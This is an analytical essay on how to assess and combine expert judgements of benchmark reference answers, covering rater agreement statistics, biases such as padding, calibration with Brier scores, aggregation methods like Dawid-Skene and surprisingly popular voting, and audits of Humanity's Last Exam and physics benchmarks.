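Researchers who find poor agreement may hope that severity explains it. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a tool that answers plain-language questions about what the parts of a neural network do. Fifteen people, ranging from beginners to experts, rated its answers about two networks from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness. The single-rater ICCs averaged 0.066 for one network and 0.060 for the other, so almost none of the variation in single ratings reflected differences between the answers.

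Chouman and colleagues say that this low figure comes from systematic differences in how raters used the scale, and that the raters agreed about which answers were better. A *consistency ICC* would test this directly because it leaves out differences in severity, which the ICC they calculated counts as disagreement. For graders A and B alone, the ICC of the kind they calculated is 0.63 and the consistency ICC is 1. If Chouman and colleagues are right, the consistency ICC of their ratings should be far above 0.06, but it is not among the four measures of reliability they report.

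The evidence they do give is weak. Experts gave lower ratings than beginners, by an average of 0.41 points for the first network and 0.65 for the second. But the raters disagreed with each other by much more than that. For the first network, two raters gave the same score 32% of the time, differed by one point 46% of the time, and differed by at least two points 22% of the time. The squared difference between them averaged at least 0.46 + 4 × 0.22, or about 1.3. Even if every comparison had been between a beginner and an expert, the 0.41 gap would contribute 0.41², or 0.17, which is about an eighth of the total. For the second network, the same calculation gives about 30%.

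Chouman and colleagues also point out that two raters were within one point of each other 76–78% of the time. But the average rating was about 4 out of 5, so most ratings were bound to be close together. Raters who picked 2, 3, 4 and 5 at random, with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 40% and 35%, would also average 4 and would be within one point of each other about 75% of the time.

Their last piece of evidence is Kendall's W, which measures how far raters agree on a ranking and runs from 0 to 1. It was low for both networks, at 0.260 for the first and 0.083 for the second. It also measures agreement about the wrong thing, such as whether the tool's answers were more coherent than useful. Raters could agree completely about that and still disagree about which answers were better.

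So the expertise gap probably explains only a small part of the low ICC. Raters with the same level of expertise may have differed a lot in severity, and a consistency ICC would adjust for those differences. If that ICC were also low, the answers might have been about equally good.

### Biases that graders share

Severity affects all of a grader's scores in the same way, whereas a bias raises or lowers scores because of a feature of the answer that shouldn't matter, such as handwriting. If all the graders share the bias, it can increase their agreement, and neither anchors nor the Rasch model will reveal it.

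Law examinations provide several examples of features that might have this effect. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, studied 79 students' answers to the same question about contracts. Answers with high grades tended to concentrate on major issues and to argue both sides while pushing for a conclusion, which are good reasons for a high grade. But they also tended to use legal jargon, and poor handwriting and errors of composition were associated with low grades.

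In Klein and Hart's earlier analysis of such answers, handwriting quality correlated with the average grade at 0.25, much more weakly than length did. ABA Journal's *Is verbosity rewarded in law school?* reports a more recent estimate by three academics at Brigham Young University that a student who earned a 3.3 on a timed essay would probably have earned a 3.4 with 923 more words.

These are all correlations, so they don't establish bias. Subtracting marks for length because of them could punish people for being thorough.

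Seeing somebody else's grade can also affect a grader. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, notes that two examiners agree more when the second knows how the first marked the script. The first examiner's mark may have influenced the second, or the second may have learned something from the first's annotations. The mark itself must have an influence at least some of the time, since reviewers of research proposals often changed their scores after seeing artificial ones. Nagl reports that German constitutional law nevertheless allows the second examiner of a law script to see the first grade.

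### Padding a review with useless text

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether length itself raises a grade. They took one review of each of ten NeurIPS papers and made a second version that was longer but no more informative. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as sentences, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

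Goldberg and colleagues then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to read either the original or the padded version of one review, together with the paper. They chose reviewers who hadn't handled the paper before and didn't tell them that the experiment was about length. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. If you picked one rating of each version of the same review at random, the padded version's would be higher 64% of the time, counting each tie as half.

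The experts also rated four specific qualities on five-point scales, and padding raised all four:

| Quality | Increase from padding |
|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 |
| Shows an understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

The experts therefore erred most on coverage, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Splitting a grade into separate criteria evidently doesn't remove this bias. More senior people may be slightly less susceptible. Padding raised overall ratings by 0.39 points among people who had supervised other reviewers at the conference and by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but the first group had only 124 members.

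An increase of 0.56 points is large for this scale. The variances in Goldberg and colleagues' model imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for severity among comparable raters and about 0.76 points for the quality of the reviews. Tripling a review's length with useless text therefore raised its score about as much as getting a rater one standard deviation more lenient would have.

The participants were volunteers who knew their ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than graders who decide whether to accept a reference answer. But the bias could easily affect how graders judge reference answers, especially when they compare an expert's concise answer with an AI model's long one.

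Goldberg and colleagues also found a large bias in how people rated reviews of their own work. They compared 418 pairs of reviews in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from other people, but the authors rated the favourable one 1.4 points higher on average. If organisers ask authors to rate their graders, they will mostly learn which graders liked the authors' answers.

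The best way to handle such biases is to remove the irrelevant feature before grading. Organisers can set a word limit, have everyone type their answers, and hide earlier grades. They can also repeat the padding experiment with their own graders. Nagl recommends similar tests for AI graders. Padding must not raise the score, and a paraphrase with the same legal content must not change it. If padding adds half a point, the organisers know roughly how much to distrust a narrow win by the longer answer. They shouldn't deduct half a point from every long answer, because the extra length of a real answer often contains something useful.

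### Calibration curves and the Brier score

To check a grader's confidence, organisers need a set of yes-or-no judgements, each with a stated probability of being right. They group the judgements given about 60%, those given about 70%, and so on, and work out the share that were right in each group. A graph of these shares against the stated probabilities is a *calibration curve*. A well-calibrated grader's curve follows the diagonal, where judgements given 70% are right 70% of the time. If the curve is below the diagonal, the grader is overconfident.

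The *Brier score* reduces all this to one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, give the example of a conference that accepts 25% of papers. If every author predicts a 25% chance of acceptance, the Brier score is

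0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.19

If every author predicts 80%, the score is 0.49.

The authors who all say 25% are perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell a good paper from a bad one. A forecaster who could tell them apart would get a lower Brier score, so the score rewards this ability as well as calibration. It also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.25 if they say 90%.

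Cooke's method tests something similar for experts who give ranges for unknown quantities. The Brier score suits graders better when they decide whether an argument is valid or whether to accept an answer.

### Authors' forecasts at NeurIPS

Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to estimate the probability that NeurIPS would accept each paper they had submitted in 2021. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%. They received 9,907 estimates for 6,278 papers. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of its submissions.

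More than 5% of the authors' estimates were 100%, and fewer than 15% were below 40%. Estimates of up to 35% were fairly well calibrated. Above that, the calibration curve was essentially flat, so papers whose authors gave them a 90% chance did no better than those given 50%.

More experienced authors did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Those whom the conference had invited to supervise reviewers had a Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for those it had invited to review papers. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, and better still by repeating the 21% given in the question.

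Authors submitted only about 27% of the possible estimates, and Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers. The conference's experiment with two committees showed that its decisions were partly random. That doesn't excuse the overconfidence, because authors who understood how random the decisions were should have given estimates closer to the acceptance rate.

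Authors were not much more reliable at judging which of their own papers was better. When authors ranked two of their papers by scientific contribution and the conference accepted only one, it accepted the lower-ranked paper 34% of the time. Co-authors who had written the same two papers disagreed on the ranking in 32% of cases. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard or impossible. At the very least, organisers shouldn't accept a reference answer just because its author is sure of it.

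The NeurIPS authors were predicting the fate of their own work, so graders who judge other people's answers may be less overconfident. With enough data, organisers can correct for overconfidence. If a grader's 90% claims have come true 60% of the time, organisers can treat the next 90% claim as 60%. This doesn't help when the calibration curve is flat, as it was for the NeurIPS authors, because the correction turns every high estimate into the same number.

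### Checking confidence without ground truth

Organisers can score a grader's confidence on seed questions, but the result may not carry over to a new argument in ethics. For the questions that matter, organisers can instead ask graders to predict something observable, such as whether a second grader will independently reach the same verdict.

Suppose a grader gives ten verdicts, each with a 90% chance that the second grader will agree, and the second grader agrees with six. The Brier score is

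(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If the grader had said 60% each time instead of 90%, the Brier score would have been 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the penalty for overconfidence, and it equals the square of the gap between 90% and 60%.

Ten verdicts are enough to suggest that something is wrong. If the true chance of agreement were 90%, six or fewer agreements would happen only about 1% of the time. But ten verdicts are too few to show how large the problem is, because six agreements out of ten are consistent with any true rate from about 26% to 88%. Organisers should wait for at least a few dozen verdicts before adjusting a grader's probabilities.

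When graders give scores instead of verdicts, the organisers should correct for severity first. Suppose A and B score four answers, and A is 90% sure that each of B's scores will be within one point of A's own. B always scores two points lower, so A is wrong about all four. After each grader's scores are centred on that grader's average, A is right about all four. A had misjudged B's severity but correctly predicted that they would closely agree on the answers' relative quality.

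When only two verdicts are possible, scoring graders on how well they predict agreement also gives them no reason to conform. A grader who expects a 20% chance of agreement and reports it has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Switching to the popular verdict and predicting 80% gives the same expected score. Rewarding graders for each agreement would instead encourage them to hide unusual views.

These predictions test whether graders know what other graders will think, not whether they know what is true. The grader with six agreements out of ten may be perfectly calibrated about the truth. Suppose this grader is right 90% of the time, the second grader is right 62.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 56.25% of cases and both wrong in 3.75%, so they agree in 60%. The first grader's mistake would then be overestimating the second grader's accuracy.

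Conversely, an ulcer specialist in 1950 could have wrongly rejected the bacterial theory and still earned an excellent Brier score by predicting with 95% confidence that a colleague would reject it too.

Organisers should ask graders separately how likely their verdict is to be right and how likely another grader is to agree with it. A grader who answers 90% to the first question and 30% to the second may be overconfident, or may know something their colleagues don't, so it is worth reading their reasons before averaging their grade with the others.

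## Turning several judgements into one reference

After correcting the scores, organisers still have to combine each answer's scores into one decision. Suppose five graders score a reference answer 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2 out of 10, and the organisers accept answers that score at least 6.5. The answer fails if they use the mean, which is 6, but passes if they use the median, or middle score, which is 7. It also passes by majority vote, because three of the five scores are above 6.5.

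These methods differ mainly in how much influence they give the grader who entered the 2. That grader lowers the mean from 7 to 6, but the median is 7 whether they entered a 2 or a 6. The mean uses more of the information and is usually a little more precise when errors are small, while the median is safer when graders occasionally make large mistakes. If the low scorer found a false step that the whole argument depends on, neither method is useful, because the answer should fail whatever scores the others gave it.

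Organisers can also let one senior grader decide. This person has the advantage of being able to read everyone's reasons, but Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, recommend treating their verdict as one more expert's opinion, because a different senior grader might have decided differently. It is also hard to identify the best grader. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) gives the example of an economic forecaster who did very well in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Results on seed questions are a better basis for choosing, if the organisers have enough seed questions.

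In the *Delphi method*, graders score the answer anonymously, and a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the scores and reasons. The graders then revise their scores, usually over two or three rounds, and the coordinator takes the median or mean of the last round. This lets graders share information without the most forceful person dominating. But graders can also see the majority view in the summary, so the scores may converge because people conform to it.

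### How many graders to average

The *Spearman-Brown formula* estimates how reliable an average of several graders' scores will be. If *r* is the reliability of one grader, such as a single-grader ICC, and *k* is the number of graders, then

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For one of Klein and Hart's law professors, *r* was 0.58. Seventeen such graders would reach 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96. In the four-answer table used earlier to calculate the ICC, *r* was 0.35, and it would take eight graders to reach 0.80:

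| Graders | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Adding a second grader raises the reliability of the average score by 0.17, but going from eight graders to sixteen raises it by only 0.09. When single graders are very unreliable, the number needed can be unrealistic. The three psychiatrists who graded AI responses about mental health had single-grader ICCs from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality they were scoring. For their average score to reach 0.80, the study would have needed ten psychiatrists for the most reliable quality and 41 for the least. Rewriting the rubric would probably be cheaper than hiring that many.

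The formula assumes equally good graders with independent errors, and it measures only reliability, not validity.

### Errors that all the graders share

Suppose three graders each give the right verdict on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if every voter is right more than half the time and they vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) starts from this theorem.

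Now suppose all the graders make the same mistake on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because they learned it from the same textbook. On the other questions, each grader is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Graders | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared error on a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|
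| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |

No panel of graders, however large, can get past 80%. With three graders, the shared error lowers the result by less than two percentage points, so organisers who use small panels would notice it only after paying for a large one and finding that it did little better.

Kohli (2026) measured this effect in AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the right one. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one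 expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors, which averaged 0.391, into a number of *effective votes*:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more similar judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher, at four to six effective votes depending on the dataset. But those were large groups of ordinary annotators, and six specialists who read each other's papers may share more errors.

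The formula for effective votes has the same form as Spearman-Brown, but it uses the correlation between graders' errors rather than between their scores. A high Spearman-Brown reliability can mislead because whatever the graders have in common counts as a sign of quality. Kohli could calculate the correlation between errors because there was an answer key. Without one, organisers can't tell whether two graders agree because they both recognise good answers or because they both dislike the same good answers.

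### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Majority voting gives a careful grader and a careless one the same weight. Cooke's method avoids this by using seed questions with known answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each grader's error rates without any known answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, where several observers may report different things about the same patient.

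For graders who pass or fail reference answers, it works like this:

1. Make a first guess about which answers are good, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and work out how often each grader passes good answers and how often each passes bad ones. Also work out what share of all answers is good.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

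Suppose step 2 shows that half the answers are good and that the graders have the following rates:

| Grader | Passes good answers | Passes bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | 90% | 10% |
| Karl | 60% | 40% |
| Lena | 60% | 40% |

Karl and Lena pass an answer and Jane fails it. If the answer is good, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If it is bad, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. The answer is four times as likely to be bad as good, so the probability that it is good is 20%, even though the majority passed it. In the next round of step 2, this answer counts as one fifth of a good answer and four fifths of a bad one.

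Multiplying the three chances is valid only if the graders err independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. It means that once we know whether an answer is good, knowing one grader's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Under this assumption, graders may agree often, but only because their verdicts all depend on whether the answer is good.

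If Karl was Lena's supervisor and they always give the same verdict, the algorithm goes badly wrong. Their verdict is always the majority, so step 2 finds that they never make mistakes, step 3 confirms all their verdicts, and nothing changes after that. Suppose Jane is right 90% of the time and Karl and Lena are right 60% of the time. The algorithm will rate Karl and Lena as perfect and Jane as barely better than chance, because she agrees with them on only about 58% of answers.

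Organisers should be suspicious of an estimated error rate of exactly zero. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out that the standard algorithm often produces such implausible values. Their software starts from a weak assumption that each grader is right about 60% of the time, and lets the data change it. This helps with small samples but doesn't account for the dependence between Karl and Lena. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) addresses that by grouping raters who depend on each other and modelling what each group has in common. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes another extension, which allows for differences in item difficulty, since these can also make graders err together.

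When its assumptions hold, Dawid-Skene can give a worthwhile gain over majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels for each of 1,500 items. Dawid-Skene recovered the right label 88.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for majority vote. But in Kohli's tests on real AI judges, Dawid-Skene and a simpler method that weights judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

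Dawid-Skene should recover the truth if each answer has one right verdict, the graders err independently and mostly do better than chance, and they share enough answers to estimate everyone's error rates. A handful of experts grading a single new question can't meet the last condition, because one answer shows no pattern from which to estimate those rates. If the same five experts grade 300 references, organisers can try the method, but they should first check whether any two graders agree suspiciously often.

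### Surprisingly popular answers

Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is Harrisburg. Anyone who knows this probably also knows that many people don't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses that extra knowledge by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted.

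*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives an example. Suppose 60% of people say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% say no and expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, which leaves 22% for no. Since 40% say no, it is more popular than predicted, so the rule picks no, which is correct.

Two possible worlds show why this works, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. In the first, perhaps 90% of people would say yes, and in the second, 60%. People know roughly how many would say yes in each world, but they aren't sure which one they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 60%, at the bottom of that range. The correct answer, here "no", always gets more votes in the world where it is correct,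 so a prediction that mixes the two worlds underestimates its share of the votes.

Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that, even with ideal respondents, two questions with different right answers can produce exactly the same votes and confidence levels.

In tests on 490 items with known answers, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge questions. The items also included 80 images of skin lesions that 25 dermatologists classified as benign or malignant.

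Their study of art prices is probably the most relevant to novel reference answers. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of saying that it was worth more than $30,000, and the majority of the professional panel said so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and the majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. Graders who know that most unconventional answers are wrong may likewise reject nearly all the good ones by majority vote. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a high price needed only about 25% of the votes.

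Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, got much weaker results for future events. Among students predicting American football games, the rule was right 51.4% of the time and majority vote 53.9%. Among those who did best on a football quiz, the rule was slightly ahead, 60.2% to 59.0%. It was also ahead by three percentage points among people who knew a lot about politics and by about one among basketball fans. But it did worse than majority vote among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics. Organisers who want to use the rule should therefore test graders' knowledge instead of asking graders to rate it themselves.

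The proof that the rule finds the best answer assumes infinitely many respondents who reason perfectly about probabilities, receive their evidence independently given the truth, and know how people would vote in each possible world. Even then, the rule finds only the answer that the available evidence supports best.

With five experts rather than infinitely many, one dissenter can decide the result. Suppose four experts call a reference sound and each expect 5% of graders to call it unsound. The fifth calls it unsound and expects 20% of graders to do the same. The average prediction for "unsound" is 8%, but the actual share is 20%, so the method picks "unsound". It would do so even if the dissenter had misread the question. Rutchick and colleagues had only three to five self-described football experts each week and judged this too few for reliable predictions.

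With conceptual questions, we also don't know how the truth would affect people's votes. We can fairly easily guess how many people would call Philadelphia the capital if it were, but nobody knows what share of philosophers would call a certain AI system conscious if it were conscious, or how much smaller that share would be if it weren't. If the truth makes no difference to how people vote, no method of counting the votes can reveal it.

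In a small panel, the predictions can still help identify dissenters whose reasons are worth reading, but the formula shouldn't be used to choose the answer. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) describes a related method that can be used to look for such people when answers are open-ended. On one question, 16 people gave a good answer and 134 gave a wrong one, and the method picked the good one.

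### Peer prediction

Graders may also hide their real opinions. A grader who wants a friend's answer accepted could predict that very few people will approve it, which would make approval look surprisingly popular. *Peer prediction* schemes discourage this by rewarding graders according to how their reports relate to those of other graders.

Paying for agreement would encourage graders to hide unusual views, so Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* rewards answers that are more common than predicted. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. With the simple averages from the Philadelphia example, people who say no get ln(40/22), or about 0.60, and people who say yes get ln(60/78), or about −0.26. Everyone also earns points for accurate predictions, so lying about what others will say loses points.

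In theory, honesty is each grader's best strategy if the other graders are honest, the group is large and everyone starts from the same background beliefs. That guarantee doesn't apply to a group of five, where each grader can shift the vote share by 20 percentage points. Even if the scheme elicits honest opinions, the graders may all sincerely believe the same mistake and report it.

### Conflicting votes and a stable ranking

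Combining many judgements can produce a stable result even when individual graders often disagree. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared research proposals written by 24 AI systems, which had all received the same titles and abstracts of earlier papers. The scientists chose the better of two proposals without knowing which system had written each. Chen and colleagues turned the over 6,000 votes into a ranking with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each system a score. The difference between two systems' scores determines how likely one system is to beat the other.

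When at least two researchers judged the same pair, they agreed about overall quality only 56.8% of the time. (Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. With so much disagreement and only about 11% of verdicts being ties, alpha should be below 0.4.) Yet when Chen and colleagues dropped a random half of the researchers, the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original.

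The size of the dataset explains most of this. Each system took part in roughly 500 comparisons. If graders prefer the better of two systems only 60% of the time, it will win about 300 of 500 comparisons, give or take 11. It is very unlikely to win fewer than half, even after the organisers drop half the votes. The 0.98 is also slightly inflated, because the original ranking includes the votes that remained. Comparing two separate halves would be a stricter test.

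Dropping graders at random removes random errors but leaves any bias that most graders share, which may include a preference for longer proposals. Among systems of similar strength, the longer proposal won about 56% of comparisons for overall quality. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the original, and between 0.75 and 0.88 across the five qualities they measured. So the ranking depends much more on how one treats length than on which researchers vote. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the longer proposals were better. Nobody carried out the proposed research either, so the ranking could be stable and still favour plans that merely sound promising.

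This stability also doesn't carry over to individual reference answers. The ranking averages over hundreds of proposals per system, whereas three graders might judge a single reference. A collection could therefore produce consistent rankings of AI systems even if many of its references are wrong.

### Keeping several references or the spread of scores

Most combination methods are designed for organisers who need one result. That makes sense for a mathematical question, but experts' answers to other questions often can't be merged. If one doctor recommends surgery and another recommends physiotherapy, there is no sensible average of the two. If the organisers choose one by majority vote, graders who use it as the reference will mark the other plan wrong.

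Elangovan and colleagues calculated how this affects scores. If 60% of experts give one answer and 40% give another, no single answer is expected to match more than 60% of experts. Another expert from the same population would be expected to score 60% against the majority answer, barely better than the 50% from flipping a coin. On 100 such questions, the expert would have almost no chance of scoring 80 or more.

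They compared this prediction with real diagnoses from chest X-rays. Five radiologists had set the answer key by majority vote, and three others had read the same images. Where the five were unanimous, the other three matched the key 95% of the time. Where the five had split three to two, the other three matched it 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. Otherwise, a weak AI system can appear as good as an expert because the uncertain cases lower the expert's score.

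This is a good argument for recording the split, although a split among five people is a rough estimate. If three of five experts choose an answer, the share of all such experts who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The calculation also measures agreement with experts, so it can't show whether the 60% or the 40% are right.

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) keeps several references instead. Each of its questions about skin conditions and wounds has at least two answers written by medical professionals, and some have more than four. The doctors who rated AI answers to the English versions of these questions could see the references but were free to disagree with them.

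Organisers with several references have to decide how to combine an answer's scores against them. Suppose an answer recommending surgery matches the surgeon's reference at 0.9 and the physiotherapy reference at 0.1, while a vague answer matches both at 0.5. Averaging gives both answers 0.5. Taking the best match gives the surgery answer 0.9 and the vague one 0.5, which is fairer to someone who commits to one defensible plan. But a bad answer can then score well by matching a single bad reference, so each reference has to be good enough to stand alone. In the English part of MORQA, the choice made little difference. For two automatic measures of text similarity, it changed the correlation with doctors' overall ratings by at most 0.06, and neither method did well.

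For a small panel and a new question, organisers should usually keep every answer that the graders' objections haven't ruled out, and record how many experts support it and why. If they must publish a single score for each reference, they can reasonably use the median of the independent, corrected scores and list the individual scores beside it. For example, an entry might show a median of 7 from five graders for the surgical plan and 6 for the physiotherapy plan, with a note that two graders would choose surgery only if the patient is otherwise healthy. Someone grading a new answer can then see that either plan is acceptable, and that an answer recommending surgery should mention the patient's health.

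## Checking references once they are in use

After organisers publish a reference, AI models answer the question many times, specialists who had no part in the review come across the reference, and new research appears. When an answer from a good model or a specialist differs from the reference, someone has to find out whether the reference, the new answer or the question is at fault. An *audit* is a fresh check of references that organisers have already accepted.

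### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be very hard for AI models. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe collecting the exam's 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author of the paper.

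Contributors first had to try their question on several leading AI models. All of the models had to fail if the question had an exact answer, and all but one had to fail if it was multiple-choice. About 13,000 questions passed, from over 70,000 attempts. This test rewards contributors for hard questions but also for mistakes, because if a contributor's solution is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly will seem to fail.

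The questions then went through two rounds of human review. In the first, one to three people with graduate degrees scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the best questions. The scoring guidelines in both rounds were mostly about whether the question was difficult, original and precise. Reviewers could say they were unsure about an answer, but they did not have to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes. According to the instructions, a whole review took three to five minutes on average.

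Nobody can properly check a graduate-level solution in that time unless the error is obvious. An hour of expert review at $100 for each of the final 2,500 questions would have cost $250,000, half the prize money.

Phan and colleagues did look for errors in other ways. Before the release, they audited two samples of 300 questions and removed or revised questions with the kinds of problem they found in the first sample. After the release, they invited the public to report errors and recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of questions in full.

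### How the filter concentrates errors

As an earlier example showed, dropping the questions that models get right makes wrong references more common among those left. The effect can be large even if few references were wrong at first. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 references are wrong, and that the models match 80% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones.

| | Right references | Wrong references | Share wrong |
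|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Matched by the models and dropped | 760 | 1 | |
| Kept | 190 | 49 | about 20% |

Better models increase the share of wrong references. If they match 95% of the right references, only about 48 right ones remain alongside the 49 wrong ones, so about half of those left are wrong.

HLE's filter could have turned a low error rate into a high one. About 19% of the attempts passed the filter. If each attempt was a separate question and wrong references always passed, an error rate of 3.3% among the submissions would have become 18% among the questions that passed. Even a careful expert could make a mistake in one solution out of thirty. This estimate is rough because contributors probably tried some questions several times.

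Organisers who recheck the surviving references should start with questions on which several models independently gave the same "wrong" answer.

### Why one audit found 29% and another 18%

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own AI research agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

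The organisers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Several experts examined each question, and its author could reply to objections. Phan and colleagues report that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, compared with 15.4% in their second audit of the whole public collection.

Much of the gap comes from the rule for counting a disagreement. When Phan and colleagues flagged every question on which a single expert dissented, their own figure rose from 18% to 25%. They consider this close to FutureHouse's approach. They defend their stricter rule because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. That is a good reason to let question writers reply. But a lone dissenter may also be the only reviewer to notice that the answer is wrong, and question writers with a prize and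 a co-authorship at stake will defend their answers.

The two audits also checked slightly different things. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published research, but some HLE answers come from the contributors' own unpublished experiments. A contributor may be right and the literature wrong, though nobody else can tell unless the contributor publishes the data. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so a paper that supports a better answer outside the list doesn't show that the reference is wrong.

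I don't think either figure is the true error rate. The organisers' 18% leaves out any wrong answer that its author persuaded the reviewers to accept, and FutureHouse's 29% may include some answers that are right. Both leave out mistakes that the experts and the literature share. If the 18% held for the whole collection, about 450 answers would be wrong or disputed. Phan and colleagues announced a version called HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update regularly in response to such criticism.

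### Regrading physics

In September 2026, a much larger audit suggested that the problem extends well beyond chemistry and biology. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists from Yale and elsewhere examine six physics tests, including HLE's physics questions. For four of the tests, they checked every question that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run to determine whether the model was wrong, an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or reference was faulty.

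| Test | Faulty question or reference | Grading error | Model error | Model's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
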